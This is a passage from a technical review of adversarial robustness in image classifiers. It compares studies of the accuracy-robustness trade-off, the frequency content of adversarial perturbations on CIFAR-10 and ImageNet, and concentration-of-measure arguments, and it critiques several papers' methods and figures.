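| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 86.5% | −5.7 | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 79.6% | −12.6 | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20/255 | 91.8% | −0.4 | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 320/255 | 75.8% | −16.5 | 39.8% |

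On MNIST, adversarial training doesn't measurably lower standard accuracy until the perturbation budget is large. On CIFAR-10, even an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, lowers accuracy more than the full budget of 0.3 does on MNIST. At 8/255, the drop is larger than the 8 points that Mądry and colleagues lost. The network here is much narrower than theirs, so part of the drop depends on the network rather than the data. On Restricted ImageNet, standard accuracy also fell steadily as the budget grew.

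At 8/255, training the CIFAR-10 network on equal parts unmodified and attacked images raised standard accuracy by about 5 points but lowered robust accuracy by about 4, so the trade-off remained.

Adversarial training can raise standard accuracy when training images are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this by training networks on subsets of each dataset. As they added images, the gain shrank, and then the ordinary network became more accurate than the robust one. They explain the gain by treating attacked images as extra training data. A small change to each pixel rarely alters which digit an MNIST image shows, so a network that learns to ignore such changes makes better use of a few examples. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet than on MNIST, and they suggest that ignoring small pixel changes may matter less for those tasks.

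### How far apart the classes are

The trade-off in Tsipras and colleagues' model exists because the two classes overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* examines whether classes in real datasets also overlap. It defines a distribution as r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and proves that every such distribution has a classifier that makes no errors under any attack with a budget below r.

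The classifier measures the distance from an input x to every class and picks the nearest class:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all possible inputs of class i. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from all others, so the answer stays the same. The classifier needs to know the whole of each class, including images that nobody has collected.

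The paper then reports the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes in four datasets. The table gives the distance for Restricted ImageNet along with the three already quoted for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. As a control, the paper also reports the distances after the images were given random labels. The last two columns show the standard accuracy of the paper's networks.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Class separation | Separation with random labels | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
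|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 99.51% | 99.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 93.81% | 83.51% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 95.85% | 91.68% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 93.47% | 90.33% |

The values for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. SVHN contains one image that appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and two near-identical images, one of them clearly mislabelled. Restricted ImageNet contains three images that appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two very noisy images. With these images included, the smallest distance would be zero on both datasets, and no classifier could label every image correctly.

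On all four datasets, the budget is less than half the class separation. Half the separation is 0.369 on MNIST, 0.106 (27/255) on CIFAR-10, 0.047 (12/255) on SVHN and 0.090 (23/255) on Restricted ImageNet. A classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust therefore exists for these images. The network architecture is also not too limited to represent such a classifier. In the paper, networks trained on data that included the test images reached a robust accuracy of 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, though having trained on the test images makes them useless as classifiers.

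The paper concludes that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification. It also notes that the model of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, and that their theorem applies only to budgets at least as large as the distance between the two class means, whereas the usual budgets are much smaller than the separations in the table.

However, the separations do not predict how much adversarial training lowers accuracy. The separation is about 7 times the budget on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet accuracy drops by almost nothing on MNIST and by 10 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN the separation is only 3 times the budget, and the drop is 4 points.

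### From a sample to the distribution

A dataset contains a tiny part of all the images that could belong to its classes. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, so the distance measured in a dataset may overstate how far apart the classes are. The paper acknowledges that its results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. It argues that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, because the test images are also far from training images of other classes, with a smallest distance of 0.220 on CIFAR-10.

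The random-label control weakens this argument. With random labels, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is 0.125, still four times the budget. By the paper's theorem, a perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for the randomly labeled images too, although there is nothing to learn from them. The average distance from an image to the nearest one with a different label is also almost the same, 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. Much of the separation on CIFAR-10 therefore reflects how thinly 50,000 images fill a space of 3,072 dimensions, rather than differences between the classes. The argument is stronger for MNIST, where random labels reduce the separation from 0.737 to 0.231.

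The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues provides another check on the separation test, because with d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, no accurate classifier for it is robust to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.108. Suppose someone drew 50,000 examples from it with these settings. The ℓ∞ distance between two examples is the largest of 3,072 differences, each with a spread of about 1.4. By a rough calculation, the closest pair from different classes would still be about 3.8 apart, or 35 times the budget. The sample would therefore pass the separation test easily, even though the distribution has no accurate and robust classifier.

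MNIST shows the same problem with real images. Jacobsen and colleagues changed the digit that people saw in 21% of their attempts within a budget of 0.3, which seems safe because it is below 0.369, half of the dataset's class separation. Images between two digits exist, but MNIST doesn't contain them. The human labelling test of Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that changes within 8/255 can also alter the class that people see in some CIFAR-10 images.

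The separation measurements show only that a benchmark with a fixed set of test images cannot by itself prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because some classifier handles all those images perfectly if they are far enough apart. The paper's conclusion may still be correct, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is about an invented distribution, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it closely enough for the bound to apply.

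### The alignment objection

In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) object that separated classes are not enough, because a test image may be far from every image of another class but even farther from the images of its own. A classifier that relies on distance would then misclassify it. They call a dataset clustered with radius R if no two images of the same class are more than 2R apart, and aligned if it is also r-separated with r larger than R. In an aligned dataset, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors.

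None of the five datasets that Park and colleagues measured is aligned. The largest ℓ∞ distance within a class is 1.0 in all five, while the separations range from 0.067 on CIFAR-100 to 0.737 on MNIST. A nearest-neighbour classifier using ℓ∞ distance reached 78.9% accuracy on MNIST, 18.2% on CIFAR-10, 21.2% on Restricted ImageNet and 4.5% on CIFAR-100. With Euclidean distance, its accuracy rose to 96.9% on MNIST and 35.5% on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is intrinsic to the input space.

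That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Alignment guarantees that a nearest-neighbour classifier works, but other classifiers don't need it. Ordinary networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is very far from aligned. Alignment is also nearly impossible in the ℓ∞ norm, because the distance between two images is 1.0 if even one pixel is black in one and white in the other. The nearest-neighbour classifier also fails on unmodified images, so its failure doesn't show a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The objection works better as a point about learning. The classifier in the separation theorem depends on knowing the full extent of each class, and the nearest-neighbour results show that pixel distances to training images provide little of that information, especially for photographs.

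The separation reported for CIFAR-100 is also in doubt. Park and colleagues report 0.067 in the ℓ∞ norm, barely more than twice the customary budget of 8/255. But they report 0 in the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which means that some pair of identical images has different labels. The ℓ∞ distance between those images is also 0, so the 0.067 makes sense only if that calculation left out the duplicates. Their value for Restricted ImageNet, 0.235, also differs from the 0.180 in the earlier paper. The difference may come from excluding different images or resizing them differently, since either can change a measurement that depends on a single closest pair.

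Park and colleagues then look for alignment in a network's internal features, where distances are more meaningful. Their training method pulls the features of attacked images towards those of unmodified images of the same class and pushes them away from those of other classes. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, it reached 91.0% standard accuracy, 1.9 points below ordinary training, and 52.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the drop in standard accuracy was several times larger, at 8.9 points, and the network reached 66.1% standard and 19.0% robust accuracy. In the same comparison, plain adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.4 on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 38.2%, below the 44.0% of the 2017 network, so the baseline was weak and the improvement in robustness is probably overstated.

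### The cost as a shortage of data

A third explanation requires neither overlapping classes nor unreliable features. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression problems in which the best predictor has no standard error and no robust error, so accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict. They showed that adding perturbed inputs with correct labels to the training data can still raise the standard error.

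When there are fewer examples than coordinates, many predictors fit the data exactly, and training chooses the one with the smallest weights. Adding perturbed inputs changes which predictor that is. The new predictor fits the perturbed inputs but may be worse in other directions that matter for ordinary inputs. With enough examples, only the best predictor fits them all, so the problem disappears. They propose robust self-training, in which an ordinary classifier labels extra images and the robust classifier also learns from those. They prove that in noiseless linear regression this improves robustness without raising the standard error, and they report that on CIFAR-10 it improved both standard and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

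Under this account, the drop in accuracy comes from having too few examples and should shrink as data grows, whereas in the model of Tsipras and colleagues it comes from overlapping classes and should settle at a fixed level. The experiments with small subsets seem to support the second prediction, since adversarial training went from improving accuracy to reducing it as the number of images increased. But those subsets were small parts of datasets with at most a few hundred thousand images, and a drop that first grows and later shrinks would fit both sets of results.

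Several results on CIFAR-10 favour the explanation that adversarial training reduces accuracy because there is too little training data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports that an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of the unmodified training images but only 83.51% of the test images. The gap was 16 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network, and it grew to 50 under attack. Adversarial training therefore barely reduced accuracy on the training images, and the loss appeared only on new ones. However, large networks can memorise their training images, so the same pattern would appear even if the classes overlapped.

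The paper also tested dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting and was not among the remedies Rice and colleagues tried. Adding dropout to TRADES on SVHN raised standard accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, the same combination raised standard accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy from 46.63% to 49.01%. Because both accuracies improved together, the networks trained without dropout had not reached the limit of any trade-off between them. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. The paper does not mention early stopping in its training schedule, so stopping earlier might also have produced some of dropout's benefit.

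The strongest evidence is the CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with generated images. It is much more robust than the wide network of Mądry and colleagues and has higher standard accuracy, 93.68% against 87.3%. An ordinary wide residual network reaches about 96%, so most of the former 8-point loss of accuracy has gone. The comparison somewhat favors the robust network, because it is larger and the ordinary one was trained without generated images. The remaining gap of 2 or 3 points is also compatible with a small real overlap between classes.

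Researchers continue to propose new methods because adversarial training still reduces standard accuracy, a loss that Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe as significant in *Generalist++*. They train one copy of a network on unmodified images and another on attacked ones, then regularly average the two copies' weights and continue training both from the average. This approach treats the cost as an optimisation problem, in which the two goals interfere with each other during training. It doesn't assume that the data also limit accuracy, but it doesn't rule that out.

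### ImageNet without adversarial defences

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* often comes up in discussions of the trade-off, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy adversarial training loses, because none of the networks it studied was adversarially trained. It compared 18 published ImageNet networks, from AlexNet in 2012 to NASNet in 2017, with standard accuracies between 41.5% and 82.7%. For 1,000 validation images, it searched for the smallest change to the image that made each network give a wrong answer. The more accurate networks were easier to fool, and the average size of that change, in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the network's error. The family of architectures mattered more than the number of weights, and within some families deeper networks were slightly harder to fool in the ℓ∞ norm.

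The networks differ in design, input size and training recipe as well as accuracy, so the trend may not be a direct effect of accuracy. All 18 networks were also easy to fool, since ten steps of an iterated attack were enough to make each one classify most images as a particular wrong class. The study therefore suggests that pursuing standard accuracy made ImageNet networks somewhat more fragile, but it does not show how much accuracy a network must give up to become robust.

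Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained on ordinary and attacked ImageNet photographs together and raised standard accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. The key was to handle batch normalisation separately for each kind of image. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread. Attacked images have different averages from ordinary ones, so mixing the two distorts the rescaling for both. The two kinds of image shared all the other weights, and only the ordinary normalisation values were used at test time. The standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks of the time, rose by 0.7 points. A larger version reached 85.5% without extra training images, slightly more than a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram photographs.

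This gain resembles the one that Tsipras and colleagues found with few MNIST images, since in both cases the attacked images serve as additional training data. Their theorem limits the accuracy of robust classifiers, but the network of Xie and colleagues can still rely at test time on fine details that an attacker could change, so the gain doesn't contradict the theorem. Attacked images can therefore improve accuracy even on a large dataset if the network doesn't have to withstand the attacks.

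### The size of the cost in 2026

Papers rarely compare a network that has to withstand attacks with an ordinary network of the same design. In July 2026, Bunzel compared each of the 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with an ordinary network, subtracting the ordinary network's standard accuracy from the robust network's. The most informative comparison is with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, which he found for 90 of the 186. For most of the others, he used a related architecture.

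| Dataset and budget | Exact matches | Mean change in standard accuracy (points) | Smallest and largest loss (points) | Mean change with related architectures included | Most robust network: standard / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 of 98 | −7.9 | −2.2 to −15.8 | −7.6 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 of 20 | −4.0 | −0.8 to −7.0 | −3.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
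| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 of 38 | −14.0 | −6.9 to −21.5 | −17.5 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 of 30 | −8.5 | +0.4 to −20.5 | −8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The mean accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.9 points, the same as Mądry and colleagues found in 2017, but the mean covers networks from 2018 to 2024, and the more recent ones are more accurate. The average standard accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 networks rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024. On ImageNet, it rose from 62.6% to 77.4% over the same years. These averages mix different architectures, so the rise reflects better networks as well as better defences.

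The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 rows use different ℓ∞ budgets, so their similar accuracy losses don't show that robustness lowers accuracy by about the same amount on both datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are a fairer comparison because they share the same ℓ∞ budget. Accuracy falls by nearly twice as many points on CIFAR-100, in line with what Park and colleagues found when they trained the same small network on both. CIFAR-100 has both more classes and fewer images per class, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

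The CIFAR-100 figure is also the least certain. It rests on 10 networks, and including 28 approximate matches changes it by 3.5 points. The approximate matches use the accuracy of a different ordinary network, so they may overstate the loss. The ordinary accuracies come from published papers and public code, with different training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used the original recipes instead of later, improved ones, which lowers the ordinary networks' accuracy. This could explain why one robust ImageNet network was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

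Some of the paper's captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the tables give an average of 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for the standard accuracy of the robust CIFAR-100 networks, but the most robust of them has 75.13%. The captions and tables also give different reference accuracies. The tables are consistent with one another, so they are the safer source.

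Bunzel also compares the robust networks with the best ordinary ones of any design, and the losses are much larger: 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, 29.5 on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 on ImageNet. On every dataset, the best ordinary accuracy is the same whether he includes all ordinary networks or only those labelled as trained without extra data. On ImageNet, it is the 91.0% of CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. The label evidently fails to exclude such models, so the larger losses partly measure the value of extra data. The exact matches do not depend on this label.

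The RobustBench leaderboard stops in 2024. Its most robust ImageNet network reaches 62.1% robust accuracy, while networks trained on web-scale and generated images have exceeded 71% under AutoAttack. The table therefore shows how much accuracy the defences submitted to RobustBench lose, rather than the best trade-off available now.

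## Where perturbations fall in the frequency spectrum on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Image datasets also differ in how much class information lies in fine detail and how much in broad shapes, which affects the form of adversarial perturbations. Perturbations for ImageNet networks look different from those for CIFAR-10 networks. Much of the evidence that perturbations are fine-grained noise came from CIFAR-10, and for several years many researchers thought a defender could remove them by blurring the image. Blurring turned out to be a poor defence on both datasets.

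### Splitting a perturbation into frequencies

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how often its brightness rises and falls across the image. A clear sky or the outline of a large animal varies slowly and has low spatial frequency. Fur, sharp edges and pixel noise change within a few pixels and have high spatial frequency. The Fourier transform and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) both rewrite an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency and strength. For a row of N pixel values x₀ to x_{N−1}, the DCT gives frequency k the strength

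$$g[k] = c_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},$$

where c_k is a scaling constant. At k = 0 the cosine is constant, so g[0] measures average brightness. At k = N − 1 the cosine changes sign from each pixel to the next. For an image, the transform runs along the rows and then along the columns.

The transform of an attacked image is the transform of the original plus the transform of the perturbation, so researchers can study the perturbation alone. They can also remove a range of frequencies by setting their strengths to zero and reversing the transform. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter keeps the fine detail.

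Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while random pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. A perturbation with an even spectrum therefore has a far larger share of its energy in the high frequencies than a photograph does, even though it isn't concentrated there.

### Why removing high frequencies fails as a defence

Researchers expected perturbations to be high-frequency because they are hard to see and people recognise objects mainly by low frequencies. Early defences that blurred images or compressed them as JPEGs, which discards mostly fine detail, had some success and strengthened this belief. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich et al., 2021) objects that this success did not show why the defences worked, and that most of the experiments used CIFAR-10.

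*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) measured the frequency spectrum of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. Perturbations of a standard network spread almost evenly over all frequencies, so they are high-frequency only compared with photographs. With an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of photographs.

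Yin and colleagues also added one wave pattern at a time to test images and recorded how often the network misclassified them. The patterns had an ℓ2 norm of 4, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can still use many others. They conclude that defences based on removing high frequencies should not be expected to withstand a worst-case attack.

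Such a defence can still look good in weaker tests. Placing a low-pass filter in front of a CIFAR-10 network raised its average accuracy on 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur, from 77.3% to 83.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 96.3% to 92.4%.

Two papers confirmed that defended ImageNet models are vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) ran the Boundary Attack against two defences, JPEG compression and reducing each pixel value to 3 bits. The attack consistently failed to find an imperceptible change when it used ordinary random noise, but succeeded with high probability when the noise was limited to low frequencies. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) found that low-frequency attacks made the leading ImageNet defences of the time, which relied on adversarial training, roughly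 as vulnerable as undefended networks. Limiting the attack to low frequencies gave no advantage against undefended networks, which have weaknesses at other frequencies too. These perturbations were also fairly visible, at a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one.

### CIFAR-10 against ImageNet

To compare CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, Maiya and colleagues computed the gradient of the network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, applied the discrete cosine transform, and averaged over the validation images. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the gradient was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For standard networks on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, it was already strongest at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further. Describing adversarial training as a shift from high to low frequencies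 therefore fits CIFAR-10 much better than ImageNet.

Maiya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result leans more towards high frequencies than the nearly even spectrum that Yin and colleagues found. Maiya and colleagues measured gradients, while Yin and colleagues measured finished perturbations. Maiya and colleagues also displayed their results with histogram equalisation, which makes small differences look larger. The contrast between datasets is better supported than the claim that CIFAR-10 perturbations are mainly high-frequency.

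A second experiment limited the attack to a chosen set of frequencies. At each step, a modified PGD transforms the gradient g, keeps only the chosen frequencies with a mask M, and transforms back:

$$\delta_f = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(D^{-1}(D(g) \odot M)\big).$$

Here D is the DCT and α is the step size. Taking the sign spreads some of the change into other frequencies, so the ℓ∞ version stays only approximately within its band. High-frequency attacks did more damage to standard CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks did more damage to adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum, but the same frequencies remained the most vulnerable.

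The datasets also differ in which frequencies a network needs for standard accuracy. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies and randomly removed some of them from the training images. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter lowered accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

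### Adversarial training in one band

They then adversarially trained 64 networks per dataset, each against attacks limited to a single frequency. Every network resisted attacks at its own frequency well. Networks trained against middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained against low frequencies resisted attacks at a narrower range.

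This finding is compatible with Yin and colleagues' report that low-frequency training did not help against low-frequency changes, although Maiya and colleagues present the two as contradictory. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, and accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Yet the same network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Fog has more structure than its average spectrum describes, so robustness to these waves need not carry over to fog.

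To study the accuracy cost of adversarial training, Maiya and colleagues divided the gradient into a low half and a high half and weighted them differently in each training step:

$$\delta = \lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{low}}) + (1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{\text{high}}).$$

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger λ, which favours low frequencies, raised robust accuracy and lowered standard accuracy. However, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell steeply at λ = 0.9, probably because training then neglected the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose and then collapsed as λ increased, because high frequencies matter more for robustness there.

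They argue that how much accuracy a network loses depends on which frequencies training perturbs. ImageNet networks use low frequencies to recognise objects, and attacks exploit the same frequencies, so a network that learns to ignore these perturbations also loses useful information. These low frequencies resemble the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, which help accuracy but are open to attack. The experiment supports a link between frequency and the trade-off, but it does not show that perturbing the right frequencies during training would remove the trade-off.

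### The network's own frequency bias

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) replied in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* that where perturbations fall in the spectrum also depends on the network. On each dataset, they trained three networks of the same design, one with ordinary training, one with ordinary training on low-pass filtered images, and one with adversarial training. The filter kept the central half of the spectrum in each direction. The table gives each network's accuracy on unmodified images, on images reduced to the central quarter or half of the spectrum, and under PGD at 8/255.

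| Dataset | Training | Quarter of spectrum | Half of spectrum | Unfiltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 17.9% | 46.7% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-pass images | 45.3% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 57.8% | 78.6% | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 7.5% | 45.5% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Low-pass images | 22.3% | 68.9% | 67.9% | 0.0% |
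| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 33.9% | 50.3% | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 3.0% | 18.4% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Low-pass images | 5.0% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 15.0% | 32.2% | 46.6% | 23.3% |

The networks trained on low-pass images rely almost entirely on low frequencies, as the adversarially trained networks do, but they have practically no robustness. The perturbations that fool them are also concentrated at low frequencies. Relying on broad shapes may accompany robustness, but it does not make networks robust on these datasets.

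Huang and colleagues attribute the lower standard accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 network to its neglect of high frequencies. But the network trained on low-pass images also neglects them, and the table shows that it loses only 2.4 points compared with ordinary training, while the adversarially trained network loses 12.4. Most of the 12.4-point drop must therefore come from how the robust network uses the frequencies it keeps.

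They also filtered the perturbations by frequency and added the filtered versions to unmodified images. For ordinary networks, the high-frequency part of a perturbation did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They argue that an attack with full access to a network puts its changes at the frequencies to which the network is sensitive. PGD does roughly this by design, since it follows the network's gradient. If so, the dataset matters because it shapes that sensitivity during training, and adversarial training can change the sensitivity even when the dataset stays the same.

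### Image size, content and architecture

Image size alone cannot explain the differences between datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, yet different parts of the perturbation do the damage. SVHN has that size too, and its networks behave differently again. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, added a term to the training loss that penalises a network when its scores f change after low-pass filtering:

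$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(x, y) + \lambda_1 \,\| f(x) - f(x^{\text{low}}) \|_2^2.$$

Here L_CE is the cross-entropy loss and λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty. With no attacked images in training, this constraint gave 41% robust accuracy on SVHN and 0% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a budget of 0.03. SVHN digits have most of their information at low frequencies, while CIFAR-10 images have it across the whole spectrum. It is less clear why the constraint helps on SVHN, because ordinary SVHN networks are already insensitive to high-frequency noise. The two networks also differ in design, and a stronger attack might lower the 41%.

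Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs and trained new networks on them. Shrinking an image makes the same outline change faster from pixel to pixel, which should push useful information towards higher frequencies, but the perturbation gradients still followed the ImageNet pattern. Shrinking also removes the finest detail, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of size.

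The best evidence about content comes from *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020). For each of several frequency bands, the paper measured the margin, which is the size of the smallest ℓ2 change in that band that altered a network's answer. A small margin means the network is easy to fool. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

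They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every image, which moves the information without losing any, and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, though not as an exact mirror image. The networks had the same design as before, so the change must come from the data. On CIFAR-10, they removed the high frequencies from the training images. The new network reached 89.7% test accuracy and became much harder to fool with high-frequency changes. Training a network on the original images and then for a few more epochs on filtered ones had a similar effect.

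This result is consistent with the zero robust accuracy in the table. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margin in each frequency band separately, and a network can have a large margin at high frequencies while an attacker who can use any band fools it with low-frequency perturbations.

The evidence on architecture is less consistent. Maiya and colleagues found the same contrast between datasets with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as with residual networks. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports similar sensitivity across popular convolutional networks on ImageNet, but finds that a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, is sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, find nearly the opposite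 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, where attacks on transformers work through low and middle frequencies and attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high ones.

Part of this disagreement may come from the method. Chen and colleagues low-pass filtered both attacked and unmodified images and compared a network's accuracy on the two. If a network cannot recognise heavily blurred images even without an attack, the attack can barely lower its accuracy, and the low frequencies appear harmless. Ordinary convolutional networks have this problem, as the 18.4% on half-spectrum Tiny ImageNet shows. A transformer that recognises blurred images better would appear more vulnerable at low frequencies even if the perturbations were alike. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by filtering only the perturbation, and found low frequencies more damaging to a convolutional network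 on Tiny ImageNet.

### Newer attacks and larger images

The contrast between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also appears in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, which compares PGD perturbations at each dataset's customary budget. A standard ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network did, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer did. The paper scaled each spectrum separately to a range from 0 to 1, so the comparison covers the shape of the spectra but not the size of the perturbations.

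Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, compared original and attacked images using wavelets, which record where in an image a frequency occurs. They found the largest changes in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, and an attack that combined these parts with the lowest band succeeded 99% of the time on average across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. However, they measured change by the similarity between the two images within each band. The same perturbation lowers this similarity more in bands where the original has little content, so the measure does not show how the perturbation itself is distributed across frequencies.

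Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also vulnerable at several frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked such models on 400 samples at 8/255. Low-frequency PGD succeeded in 79% of cases and high-frequency PGD in 82%, so an attacker would still have an effective method if a defense filtered out either band.

The attack method can also change the spectrum. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative model, then decodes it back into pixels. The decoder tends to produce smooth, structured changes, so the perturbations cluster near zero frequency, while attacks that follow pixel gradients keep more high-frequency content. A detector tuned to the spectrum of PGD perturbations could therefore miss these latent-space perturbations. Yin and colleagues warned in 2019 that the statistics of perturbations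 depend on how the attacker makes them, and that overlooking this had led to many false claims about detection.

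## Whether high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable for real images

Small perturbations fool ordinary networks on every photograph dataset discussed so far, although the frequency content of those perturbations varies with the dataset, the network and the attack. One proposed explanation is that images have thousands of values, and in a space with so many dimensions almost every point lies close to a misclassified point. If this were true of photographs, no training method could make a classifier robust. Several theorems prove it for invented distributions, but researchers disagree about whether photographs resemble those distributions.

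### Concentration of measure

On a globe of radius 1, the southern hemisphere and all points within 0.1 of it cover about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same region covers almost the whole surface. A bound used in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) implies that fewer than one point in seven million lies more than 0.1 from the hemisphere.

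The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates, each typically has a size of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. The height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point lies in a thin band around the equator, and a step of 0.1 south crosses it. Among sets that cover half of the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when extended by a fixed distance, so nearly every point is also within 0.1 of any other such set. This effect is called concentration of measure. If a classifier's errors, or the inputs it assigns to other classes, cover half of the sphere, almost every input is close to one of them.

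### Two concentric spheres

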